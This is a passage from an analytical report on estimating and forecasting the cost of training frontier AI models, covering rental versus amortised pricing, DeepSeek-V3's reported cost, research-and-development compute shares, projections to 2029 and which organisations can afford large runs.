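To estimate training costs from rental prices, Cottier and colleagues matched each model with its likely provider, such as Google Cloud for Google's laboratories and Microsoft Azure for OpenAI, and used the price from the date closest to when the developer probably obtained the chips. By default they used the price for a three-year commitment, because quotes they requested from providers were often well below the listed rates.

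In the example, this method also gives roughly twice the cost of the purchase-based one if the H100s are assigned realistic system prices. Hardware and energy then cost $87 million, while renting 70.2 million hours at the April 2026 contract rate of $2.40 an hour costs $169 million. With the paper's factors, though, owning an H100 costs $2.01 an hour before any finance or buildings, more than the $1.70 customers paid to rent one in October 2025. Providers probably would not have offered that price if the factors were right.

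The estimates could be checked against developers' own reported costs for only two models. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B lists $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, which an international group of researchers trained on a public grant, the final run's share of the project's energy implies a cost of about $1.2 million. The rental method gave $2 million and the amortised method $0.8 million. Two small models are not enough to show which method is better, and OPT's hourly figure may itself be a rental price, which would favour the rental method.

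### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it said matched leading closed models, and many people took $5.6 million to be its total training cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how DeepSeek calculated the figure. DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips.

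| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The number of hours is credible. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the six-FLOP rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. Over 2.664 million hours, that is about 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, so reaching this rate did not require unusually good utilisation. An Epoch AI analysis also found it implausible that DeepSeek had misreported the cost.

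DeepSeek states that its $2 hourly rate is an assumption. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a general scaling formula to estimate that the same run took 2.5 million GPU-hours, within about 10% of DeepSeek's count. But it estimates a cost of only $2.9 million, and nearly all of the difference in cost comes from its lower hourly rate of about $1.16.

| What the figure covers | Cost |
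|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chip-hours at $1.16 | $3.2 million |
| The same hours at $2 | $5.6 million |
| The same hours at $3 | $8.4 million |
| Buying the 2,048 chips in the cluster | $88 million |
| All servers available to DeepSeek | $1.6 billion |

The $88 million estimate is based on a reported price of about $280,000 for an eight-GPU H800 server, multiplied by the 1.23 network factor. DeepSeek needed all those chips for about two months, so, as with GPT-4, the cost of acquiring the chips exceeds the cost of using them for the run.

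The last row is an estimate by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), who call the $6 million figure wrong in the SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeek Debates*. They estimate that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs, which would cost another $944 million to operate. Their better argument is that the $5.6 million leaves out the several months a team spent developing one of the techniques that made the model cheap to run. DeepSeek had itself said that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. But $1.6 billion is not the cost of DeepSeek-V3 either, because the two companies also use those servers for trading, serving customers and other models.

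During post-training, DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series. The 5,000 hours do not include the compute used to create that model.

### Reinforcement learning and failed runs

After pre-training, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. The chips spend most of their time generating these attempts one token at a time, which uses their arithmetic units inefficiently. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% utilisation for pre-training on H800s. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Both ranges are lower than the one for pre-training, but the difference between them suggests that the true figure is hard to estimate.

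Low utilisation makes each operation more expensive. Suppose a fifth of the 10^26 FLOP go into reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, while the rest run at 40%. That fifth needs four times as many chip-hours per operation as the rest, which raises the hardware cost of the GB300 run by 60%, from $89 million to $142 million. A forecaster who knows only a model's total FLOP can easily miss this increase.

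The amount of post-training varies widely across published examples. Post-training took 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours. For MiniMax-M1, *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a three-week reinforcement-learning stage that used 512 H800s and cost $0.53 million, excluding the cost of the model it started from.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, gives a fuller account of its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) argue that a single dollar figure is a poor guide to the resources a model needs, and report elapsed time instead. The project used 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per H100 per hour. Pre-training and its follow-up stages took 47 days and post-training took 9, with several attempts at each post-training stage to find good settings.

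The 56 days include evaluation, restarts after crashes, and 9.5 days when pre-training used only half of the chips. The main pre-training stage used about 980,000 chip-hours, 71% of the 1.38 million that the $2.75 million pays for, so that stage alone would cost just under $2 million. Even the larger figure excludes the research that produced the team's best recipe.

### Experiments and the rest of the compute budget

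To include that research, Cottier and colleagues multiply the compute of the final run by a development factor, with a median of 2.2 and a 90% interval of 1.2 to 4. The evidence for this factor is thin but reasonably consistent. The developers of OPT-175B put the total at roughly twice the largest run, and smaller models took about 63% of BLOOM's compute, which implies a factor of 2.7. GPT-3's smaller versions add only 14%, but that leaves out failures and other experiments. The method gives a hardware cost of $90 million for the whole development of GPT-4.

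Newer evidence from company accounts suggests a larger multiple. Denain and Wu compared what three developers spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. They allowed for a one-quarter delay between the spending and the release.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share in final runs | R&D compute per dollar of final run |
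|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

The spending totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their stock-market filings, while OpenAI's come from press reports of documents shown to investors. Those documents included a projection for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to assume that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years.

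The cost of the final runs is less certain. OpenAI's largest was probably GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates its cost by assuming 40,000–100,000 H100s running for 90–165 days at $1.50–3 per GPU-hour. The geometric mean of each range gives about $390 million, but using all the low or all the high values gives $130 million or $1.2 billion. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run might have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%.

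The totals may be too low, which would make the final-run shares even smaller. Z.ai's R&D figure leaves out hardware that the company owns. For MiniMax, a separate Epoch AI breakdown gives $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025, almost exactly what Denain and Wu give for four quarters. Both figures can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in the last quarter of 2024. If the true four-quarter total is higher, final runs took less than 22.6% of it.

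These ratios are higher than the development factor partly because they include basic research, synthetic data, and models that the company never released, some of which will benefit later models. They also measure dollars rather than FLOP, which raises them further because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. A developer with an established recipe might repeat a run for little more than the cost of the run itself, but a company that has to discover the recipe should budget for several times that cost. The best available range is 4 to 10 times.

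Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since published larger and more recent totals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers and at most $640 million on free access to Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude, up from about 52% a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that R&D's share of OpenAI's compute fell between 2024 and 2025, to roughly half, with serving taking roughly the other half.

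Anthropic does not say how much of its $5.93 billion went into final runs. If the share was between OpenAI's 9.6% and MiniMax's 22.6%, final runs cost $0.6–1.3 billion over six months, spread across several models. Dividing $5.93 billion by the number of models released would give a far higher cost per run, but much of that would be spending on experiments and internal use.

### Staff, data and a fuller total

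R&D staff accounted for 29–49% of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in full, or 19–33% if staff equity is excluded. Gemini Ultra is at the top of the range because Google's cheap TPUs kept its hardware cost low and its paper named 941 contributors, whose working time the researchers had to guess.

Company accounts suggest that staff remain a large cost. Staff made up 15% of MiniMax's expenses in the first three quarters of 2025 and 23% of Z.ai's in the first half, according to Epoch AI, though these figures include employees who do no research. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $7.33 billion in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The other $5.3 billion, 42% of the total, covers staff, marketing and everything else. Before the filing, Epoch AI had used press reports to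 estimate total expenses of $9.7 billion, so such estimates can fall well short of the total even when they come close on compute.

Data costs are harder to estimate. R&D compute includes the cost of generating synthetic data, because that uses chips, but it doesn't include data licences or payments to people who write or check training examples. Cottier and colleagues leave both out, so any total built on their method is too low by an unknown amount.

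For the 16-bit run on GB300s, the fuller costs look like this:

| Scope | Cost |
|---|---|
| Final run, hardware and energy | $92 million |
| With experiments and failed attempts, at a factor of 2.2 | $200 million |
| With R&D staff at 29–49% of the total | $290–400 million |
| All R&D compute, if final runs take 9.6–22.6% of it | $410–960 million |

The last row excludes staff, so it is an alternative to the two rows above it, not an addition to them. The $92 million already uses the paper's high server factor. Starting from system prices instead gives $72 million for the final run and lowers every row by a little over a fifth.

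## Projecting training costs under different price paths

A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $92 million on GB300s at 2026 prices. To project from this to the cost of a frontier run in 2029, a forecaster can extend the past growth of training costs, or project training compute and price-performance separately and divide the first by the second. The first method needs less information, and one forecast that used it is now old enough to check.

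### The 2.4-times trend and its record

Cottier and colleagues collected 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, and fitted an exponential trend to the amortised cost of their hardware and energy. Costs grew 2.4 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The most expensive model was GPT-4, at $40 million in March 2023. The start of 2027 is 3.8 years later, so the trend gives

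$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

The paper rounds this to $1 billion. The interval on the growth rate alone gives a range of $560 million to $2.3 billion. Excluding models trained on TPUs, whose chip costs are estimates, raises the growth rate to about 3 times a year and the forecast to around $2.5 billion. Release date explains only 58% of the variation in log cost. The forecast also applies the growth rate from the top ten models to the single most expensive one.

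Few cost estimates exist for later models.

| Model | Released | Cost of the final run | Trend at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | "A few tens of millions of dollars" | $220 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About $390 million ($130 million to $1.2 billion) | $220 million |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | Less than roughly $90–230 million | $480 million to $1.1 billion |

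The first figure comes from an Anthropic statement on Willison's blog (2025), and the second is Epoch AI's estimate. The second looks high against the trend because it uses rental prices, which gave costs about twice as high on average in Cottier and colleagues' data. If GPT-4 cost $80 million at rental prices, their rental-based growth rate of 2.5 times a year gives $480 million for February 2025, which puts GPT-4.5 about on trend.

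The third row converts a disclosed compute figure into dollars. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). 10^26 FLOP costs $92 million on GB300s and $141 million on H100s, or about $230 million on H100s if a fifth of the operations go into inefficient reinforcement learning.

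No developer seems to have published the cost of its largest 2026 run, so the forecast is still unconfirmed. At GB300 costs, $1.1 billion buys about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and a model trained with that much compute would confirm the forecast. Anthropic's final runs probably cost $0.6–1.3 billion in total in the first half of 2026, enough for at most one such model. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says developing a cutting-edge model costs multiple billions of dollars, but it doesn't explain how it reached that figure, which includes experiments as well as the final run. If development cost $3 billion and the final run took between a tenth and a quarter of that, the run cost $300–750 million.

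A more aggressive forecast has been less accurate. Cottier and colleagues report that in April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected a single training run to cost close to $1 billion that year and up to $10 billion within two more years. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on all its compute and infrastructure in 2025.

The 2.4-times trend is best used to project the cost of the industry's most expensive training run. For a typical frontier release in 2026, its projection is several times too high, at least at Anthropic.

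### Three years at five times the compute

The other method compounds the ratio of the two growth rates:

cost after n years = cost today × (growth in compute ÷ growth in price-performance)^n

Training compute for leading language models is growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The table starts from a $100 million run in 2026, a round number close to the GB300 example. Readers with a different starting cost can scale every figure in proportion. The three rates come from Epoch AI's sales-weighted series, where 6% is the growth from 2023 to mid-2024, 23% is the improvement of 2024's purchases over 2023's, and 49% is the trend for 2023–2025.

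| Growth in price-performance | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices rise 15% a year, chips unchanged | $575 million | $3.3 billion | $19.0 billion |
| 0% | $500 million | $2.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 6% | $472 million | $2.2 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 23% | $407 million | $1.7 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 49% | $336 million | $1.1 billion | $3.8 billion |

All figures are in 2026 dollars. Even at the fastest rate of improvement in the table, 49% a year, the cost grows almost 38-fold in three years because compute grows 125-fold. With no improvement, the cost in 2029 is 3.3 times as high as it is at that rate.

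The top row is a stress test that assumes three price rises of around 15% in a row on the same chips. Nvidia plans one such rise in early 2027, but three in a row would be extraordinary, and Rubin is already a better chip than the GB300 for 8-bit training. In a milder version, prices rise for one year while the chips stay the same, followed by two years of improvement at 49% a year. That path ends at $6.5 billion, almost the same as the 23% row, so assuming 23% a year is a reasonable way to allow for one bad year.

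The costs in the table are amortised, so they include only the part of the hardware's price that each run uses up. For a 100-day run on new chips, the full price is about 11 times that amount, so the 2029 runs would require roughly $40 billion of equipment in the bottom row and $140 billion in the row with no improvement. A run of 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days would take about 1.45 million GB300s using 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia expected to have shipped about 10 million Blackwell and Rubin accelerators by the end of 2026, so the industry could assemble that many, but it is less clear whether one developer could.

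### When the budget is fixed

The table assumes that the developer trains the planned model whatever it costs. A developer with a fixed amount of money has to do the calculation the other way round:

growth in training compute = growth in budget × growth in price-performance

If $100 million buys 10^26 FLOP in 2026, the same price paths give these run sizes in 2029:

| Growth in price-performance | Budget stays at $100 million | Budget grows 2.4 times a year |
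|---|---|---|
| Prices rise 15% a year, chips unchanged | 0.7 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 0% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 14 × 10^26 |
| 6% | 1.2 × 10^26 | 16 × 10^26 |
| 23% | 1.9 × 10^26 | 26 × 10^26 |
| 49% | 3.3 × 10^26 | 46 × 10^26 |

Expensive compute does not raise the cost of training here at all. It makes the run smaller, or delays it until the developer can afford the original size. The length of the delay is

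delay in years = ln(price increase) ÷ ln(annual growth in affordable compute)

A 15% price rise delays a developer by about one month if the compute it can afford grows fivefold a year. The delay is about four months for a developer with a flat budget, whose affordable compute grows only with price-performance, at 49% a year.

The assumption of fixed compute suits a frontier developer with ready access to capital and a run already planned. Its contracts often set the number and price of chips years ahead, so changes in market prices take time to affect it. The assumption of a fixed budget suits universities, projects on public grants such as BLOOM, and start-ups between funding rounds. A large cloud company falls between the two. It announces its capital spending for the year, so higher component prices that year mean it buys fewer chips, but it can raise the next year's budget.

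In a shortage, a developer may have the money for chips but be unable to get them. According to Infobae's *La IA crece más rápido de lo que su propio creador puede manejar* (2026), Anthropic had planned to grow up to 10 times in a year but grew at an annualised rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026. Amodei linked the company's usage limits to the resulting lack of computing capacity. For such a developer, the forecaster should estimate compute from expected chip deliveries and then multiply by the price.

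Other demands on a developer's existing chips can also limit a training run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. Using about half the fleet for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", in You's words, because OpenAI also needed the chips to serve customers and run experiments.

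### How demand responds to price

Fixed compute and fixed budget are two points on a scale. Economists describe it with the price elasticity of demand, ε, roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If ε is constant, purchases are proportional to price^(−ε) and spending to price^(1−ε). For a 15% price rise:

| Elasticity | Compute bought | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed compute) | Unchanged | +15% |
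| 0.5 | −7% | +7% |
| 1 (fixed budget) | −13% | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | −19% | −7% |

There seems to be no published measurement of this elasticity for training compute. Epoch AI's sales data are a rough substitute, because price-performance improved slowly in one year and quickly in the next. The quarterly figures add up to spending of $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars.

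| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | +23% | +91% |
| Spending | × 3.1 | × 1.6 |
| Compute bought | × 3.8 | × 3.1 |

In 2025, when a dollar bought more compute, spending growth slowed sharply while compute growth changed much less. This is closer to what we would expect if buyers had fixed compute targets than if they had fixed spending plans, which would have led them to buy far more compute that year. But these are only two observations, and the first starts from the very low sales of early 2023. Manufacturers also could not make enough chips to meet demand in either year, so limits on packaging and memory could have produced the same pattern with any elasticity of demand.

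Rental prices also don't show how much buyers would have cut back if the price alone had changed, since H100 rates rose in 2026 mainly because demand had increased.

The clearest reactions to cost come from companies that use AI models. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Uber apparently spent its annual AI budget in four months and then capped use at $1,500 per employee per month, and that Walmart introduced similar caps. Neither company trains frontier models, but fixed budgets like these affect training indirectly, because customers' payments help fund the next training run.

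An elasticity between 0 and 0.5 seems a fair guess for frontier developers while chips are scarce, and one near 1 for everyone else. At 0.5, the stress test in the scenario table ends with a training run that costs $15.4 billion instead of $19 billion and is about a fifth smaller.

### How fast training compute is growing

The fivefold growth rate deserves more suspicion than any of the price paths, since a small change in it compounds into a large one. The 2029 cost of a run that costs $100 million in 2026 varies as follows:

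| Growth in training compute | Price-performance 0% | Price-performance 23% | Price-performance 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 3 times a year | $2.7 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 5 times a year | $12.5 billion | $6.7 billion | $3.8 billion |

Moving from 5 to 3 times a year cuts the cost by a factor of 4.6, more than the whole range of price-performance does.

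Most developers keep their training compute secret, so trends depend on outsiders' estimates. Kaplan's disclosure in December 2026 showed that those estimates can be far off, since public figures for Claude models had typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, said that the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP included some that advanced the frontier, and that some used much less compute than that. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a later clarification that the FLOP count includes reinforcement learning.

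The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5, about 63,000 H100s running for 122 days, comes to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If training compute followed the trend and grew 5 times a year from there, the largest new model of December 2026 would use about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Most of that year's Claude models used less than a fortieth of that amount.

The disclosure doesn't refute the trend, because the trend follows the largest models and Kaplan was describing most of Anthropic's models. A reply to backslashN points out that the wording doesn't rule out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, used more. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, although Anthropic can't see their figures.

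OpenAI's account of its own progress gives compute a larger role. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 for recent models. A footnote attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The footnote doesn't separate the two, so outsiders can't calculate how much OpenAI's training runs grew.

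There are other reasons to doubt that fivefold growth can last. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, the first such decrease between GPT generations. Josh You told Transformer that releasing a model 100 times larger every three years would require an "ambitious" fivefold increase in capacity each year. Epoch AI's sales data show that the compute customers bought grew only 3.1 times in 2025. Second Thoughts says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000 times since the start of 2022, or about fivefold a year, but again gives no method. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while if runs use a larger share of the chips or last longer. Cottier and colleagues cite a trend of training times lengthening 1.2 times a year. Combined with 3.1-fold growth in supply, that would let training compute grow about 3.7 times a year if runs used a constant share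 of the chips.

For the largest runs, growth of 5 times a year is a defensible forecast for 2027. After that, 3 to 4 times a year is a better central assumption, with 5 as the high case. For a developer like Anthropic, whose typical release has stayed under 10^26 FLOP, 2 times a year is a sensible low case.

Development can be expensive even when final training runs are smaller. If developers use most of their chips to look for better methods, a forecast of final-run costs covers a shrinking share of their spending.

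### The cost of a given capability

Better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the training method. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share one method and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b then rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

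e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from twelve models. The original Llama family gives a 5-fold gain per year and Llama 2 gives a 4-fold gain, but Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain, and the researchers could not explain why.

A forecaster can combine this gain with price-performance to estimate what it will cost to match a model that costs $100 million in 2026. With price-performance growing 49% a year:

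| Efficiency gain per year | Cost in 2027 | Cost in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $67 million | $30 million |
| 6 times | $11 million | $140,000 |
| 50 times | $1.3 million | $240 |

It is unrealistic to expect to train a copy of a 2026 frontier model for $240 in 2029, because the top of the range can't persist for three years. Even $140,000 is doubtful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. As the run needed for a fixed capability shrinks, it benefits less from methods that developers found at the frontier. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for this, so they assumed the same gain at every scale. Their estimate of 6 is most useful for forecasts one year ahead.

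Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm, such as better architectures and optimisers, have produced a gain of less than 10 times since 2018, or about 30% a year. That figure excludes several other kinds of progress, including longer context windows. A much higher estimate comes from the post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. One commenter objected that it relies on models such as Grok 3, whose developer is widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Matching an inefficient model with less compute is easy and shows little about how fast the best methods improve.

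Kaplan's correction affects these estimates too. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose 0.55 units a year. With k at 0.168, that is equivalent to multiplying compute by 26 each year, the product of 4.5-fold growth in compute and a roughly 6-fold gain in efficiency. If the estimate of compute growth is too high, the estimate of efficiency gain is too low. The efficiency gain must have been nearly 9-fold a year if compute really only tripled, and about 13-fold if it only doubled.

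Anthropic tracks its gains in training efficiency as "compute multipliers", where a multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute. A chart of these multipliers in its investor presentation rises steeply from July 2024 to October 2026, but the vertical axis has no numbers and a footnote calls the points illustrative, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026). The offering documents report that "compute efficiency" grew more than 4 times between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, but this figure measures revenue per unit of compute, so it doesn't belong in a forecast of training costs. Outside checks haven't provided a usable figure either. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that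 METR found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)).

Efficiency gains don't by themselves make frontier training cheaper. A developer that finds a sixfold efficiency gain can train last year's model with a sixth of the compute, but it usually prefers to train a much better model for the same money or more. A projection that divides by both price-performance and the efficiency gain would give 5 ÷ (1.49 × 6), a 44% annual fall in frontier cost, but the cost of the largest runs has been rising.

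The most expensive run also doesn't always produce the most capable model. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports scores from Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, which used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a pretraining loss of 0.876 and scored 137. o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149 because of large gains from reinforcement learning. A forecaster who used GPT-4.5's cost as the price of frontier capability in 2025 would have overestimated that price.

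### Assumptions in published forecasts

Forecasters often leave price-performance unstated, and it has to be worked out from their other numbers.

| Forecast | Growth in compute | Growth in price-performance | Growth in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues, to 2027 | Not an input | Not an input | 2.4 times |
| Epoch AI's current trends | 5 times | 49% | 3.4 times |
| Ho and colleagues, to October 2028 | 4.5 times, implied | None stated | 3.0 times at 49%, 4.5 times at 0% |

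Cottier and colleagues assume that price-performance grows 38% a year when they calculate how fast chips lose value. But their cost forecast extrapolates from past costs, so it assumes that growth in compute and price-performance will keep the same balance. That balance was unusually favourable. If compute grew about 5 times a year while costs grew 2.4 times, each dollar bought about twice as much training compute every year. The 38% figure can't explain this doubling, because it measures 32-bit speed and leaves out one-off gains from shorter number formats and specialised cores. Part of the gap comes from differences in the samples, since Cottier and colleagues' 41 models include image and game-playing systems, while the fivefold trend covers only language models.

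The growth rate of 2.4 times a year already includes past improvements in hardware, so dividing it by 1.49 would count those improvements twice. A forecaster who expects fewer such improvements should expect costs to grow faster than 2.4 times a year for the same growth in compute.

Ho and colleagues forecast capability but don't estimate what it would cost. They extend capability growth of 0.55 units a year for three years, and mention a slowdown in compute as one thing that could prevent it. With the efficiency gain held at 6, their forecast requires about 91 times more compute by October 2028. Starting from $100 million, the final run would cost $2.8 billion if price-performance grew 49% a year and $9.1 billion if it didn't grow. If hardware doesn't improve and $9.1 billion is too much to spend on one run, the capability forecast is less likely to hold.

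### Common errors

Four mistakes are easy to make with these formulas, and they would change the $3.8 billion result for 2029 by very different amounts.

| Error | Cost it gives for 2029 |
|---|---|
| Counting a number-format gain twice | $1.9 billion |
| Extrapolating from one launch | $1.8 billion |
| Mixing real and nominal dollars | $3.8 billion instead of $4.1 billion |
| Using unit price in place of price-performance | $22 billion |

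A forecaster can count the switch to 8-bit training twice by measuring price-performance growth from an old chip at 16 bits to a new one at 8 bits, and then halving the projected cost again because the developer is changing formats. The growth rate already includes the switch. It is safest to calculate the starting cost and the growth rate in the same format, and to apply any change of format once, as a separate step.

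The 91% improvement in 2025 came from the move to Blackwell, so extending it for three years assumes an equally large step every year. A forecast made in mid-2024 using the 6% rate of the previous year and a half would have erred in the other direction, because it would have missed the Blackwell improvement entirely.

The 49% rate is adjusted for inflation, so the $3.8 billion is in 2026 dollars, and the invoice in 2029 would be for about $4.1 billion. The difference matters mainly when comparing the result with a budget or contract in nominal dollars.

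The last error is the largest. The price of Nvidia's top chips has risen about 20% a year after inflation. A forecaster who multiplies compute by that price growth gets a cost nearly six times too high, because the calculation assumes a 2029 chip is no faster than a 2026 one.

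## Judging who can afford frontier-scale training

At late-2026 prices, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost Google about $53 million on its own chips and a start-up about $200 million at market rents. A Chinese developer that bought smuggled Nvidia servers would spend about $420 million on the same run. A forecaster therefore has to start from the price that the particular organisation pays.

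1. Choose the run, which means fixing the FLOP, the number format and the deadline. If the organisation still has to work out its own recipe, budget four to ten times the cost of the final run.
2. Find out whether it owns chips, has a long contract, or must buy or rent now.
3. Apply the price that goes with that position.
4. Compare the cost of the run with a year's revenue or budget. Compare the up-front sum, which is the purchase price or the whole contract, with cash and credit.
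5. Check that the organisation can get enough chips before the deadline.

The table uses a 16-bit run at 40% utilisation, which takes 27.8 million GB300-hours. For owners, the hourly cost is a break-even rate, calculated as in the earlier GB300 example.

| Organisation | Source of computing | Cost per GB300-hour or equivalent | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own TPUs | $1.90 | $53 million |
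| Large cloud company | Nvidia racks at $4 million | $3.10 | $86 million |
| Leading laboratory | Long contracts | $3.00–4.50 | $83–124 million |
| National programme | Nvidia racks at small-order prices | $3.60 | $100 million |
| Start-up | Market rent | $7.20 | $200 million |
| Chinese developer | Huawei chips | $6.30 | $180 million |
| Chinese developer | Rented H200s | $8.40 | $230 million |
| Chinese developer | Grey-market B300s | $15 | $420 million |

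The largest runs may use ten times as much compute, which multiplies every cost by ten.

### Google and Anthropic

Google's figure is based on Epoch AI's scores for performance per dollar, which imply that Google pays about $11,100 for enough TPU v6e chips to match the 16-bit performance of one GB300, compared with $43,000 for the GB300. The percentage saving on the whole run is smaller, because servers, networks and buildings add to the cost whichever chip is used. The table assumes Google pays as much for these as a buyer of Nvidia racks does.

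A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would need about $4 billion of such hardware. Google can plainly pay for that, since Epoch AI puts its capital spending at roughly $90 billion in 2025, including $12–13 billion on TPU chips alone. But the run would take those chips away from other uses. Epoch AI cites an analyst's claim that a shortage of TPUs has forced Google to buy Nvidia GPUs in large quantities. If so, Google pays Nvidia's price for each additional chip, and $53 million understates the cost to Google of an extra run.

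Anthropic rents most of its computing. According to 22V Research (2026), recent contracts for Rubin capacity with the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda cost about $16 million per megawatt per year. Foxconn's figures for a one-gigawatt site imply about 3.9 kilowatts per Rubin GPU, so the rent is roughly $7 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the amount of 16-bit computing a GB300 does in an hour costs about $4.50. The lower end of Anthropic's range is the $3 estimated earlier for contracts signed before the shortage.

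At $4.50, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs $1.2 billion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an "additional $5 billion" of computing costs in the third quarter of 2026. The $5 billion is probably an increase over the second quarter's $5.6 billion, since the article also reports that revenue per dollar of computing fell. That would put the quarter's computing bill at $10.6 billion, and the run would cost about a ninth of it.

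The company's contracts are a harder test than any single run. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year of September 2026. Three figures bear on whether Anthropic can pay:

- Revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, which covers the first year's commitments but leaves little for staff and everything else.
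- The stock-market listing brought in a large reserve. Anthropic (2026) reports the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83. After subtracting the founders' shares and adding a $26 billion private placement, the company received about $118 billion before fees.
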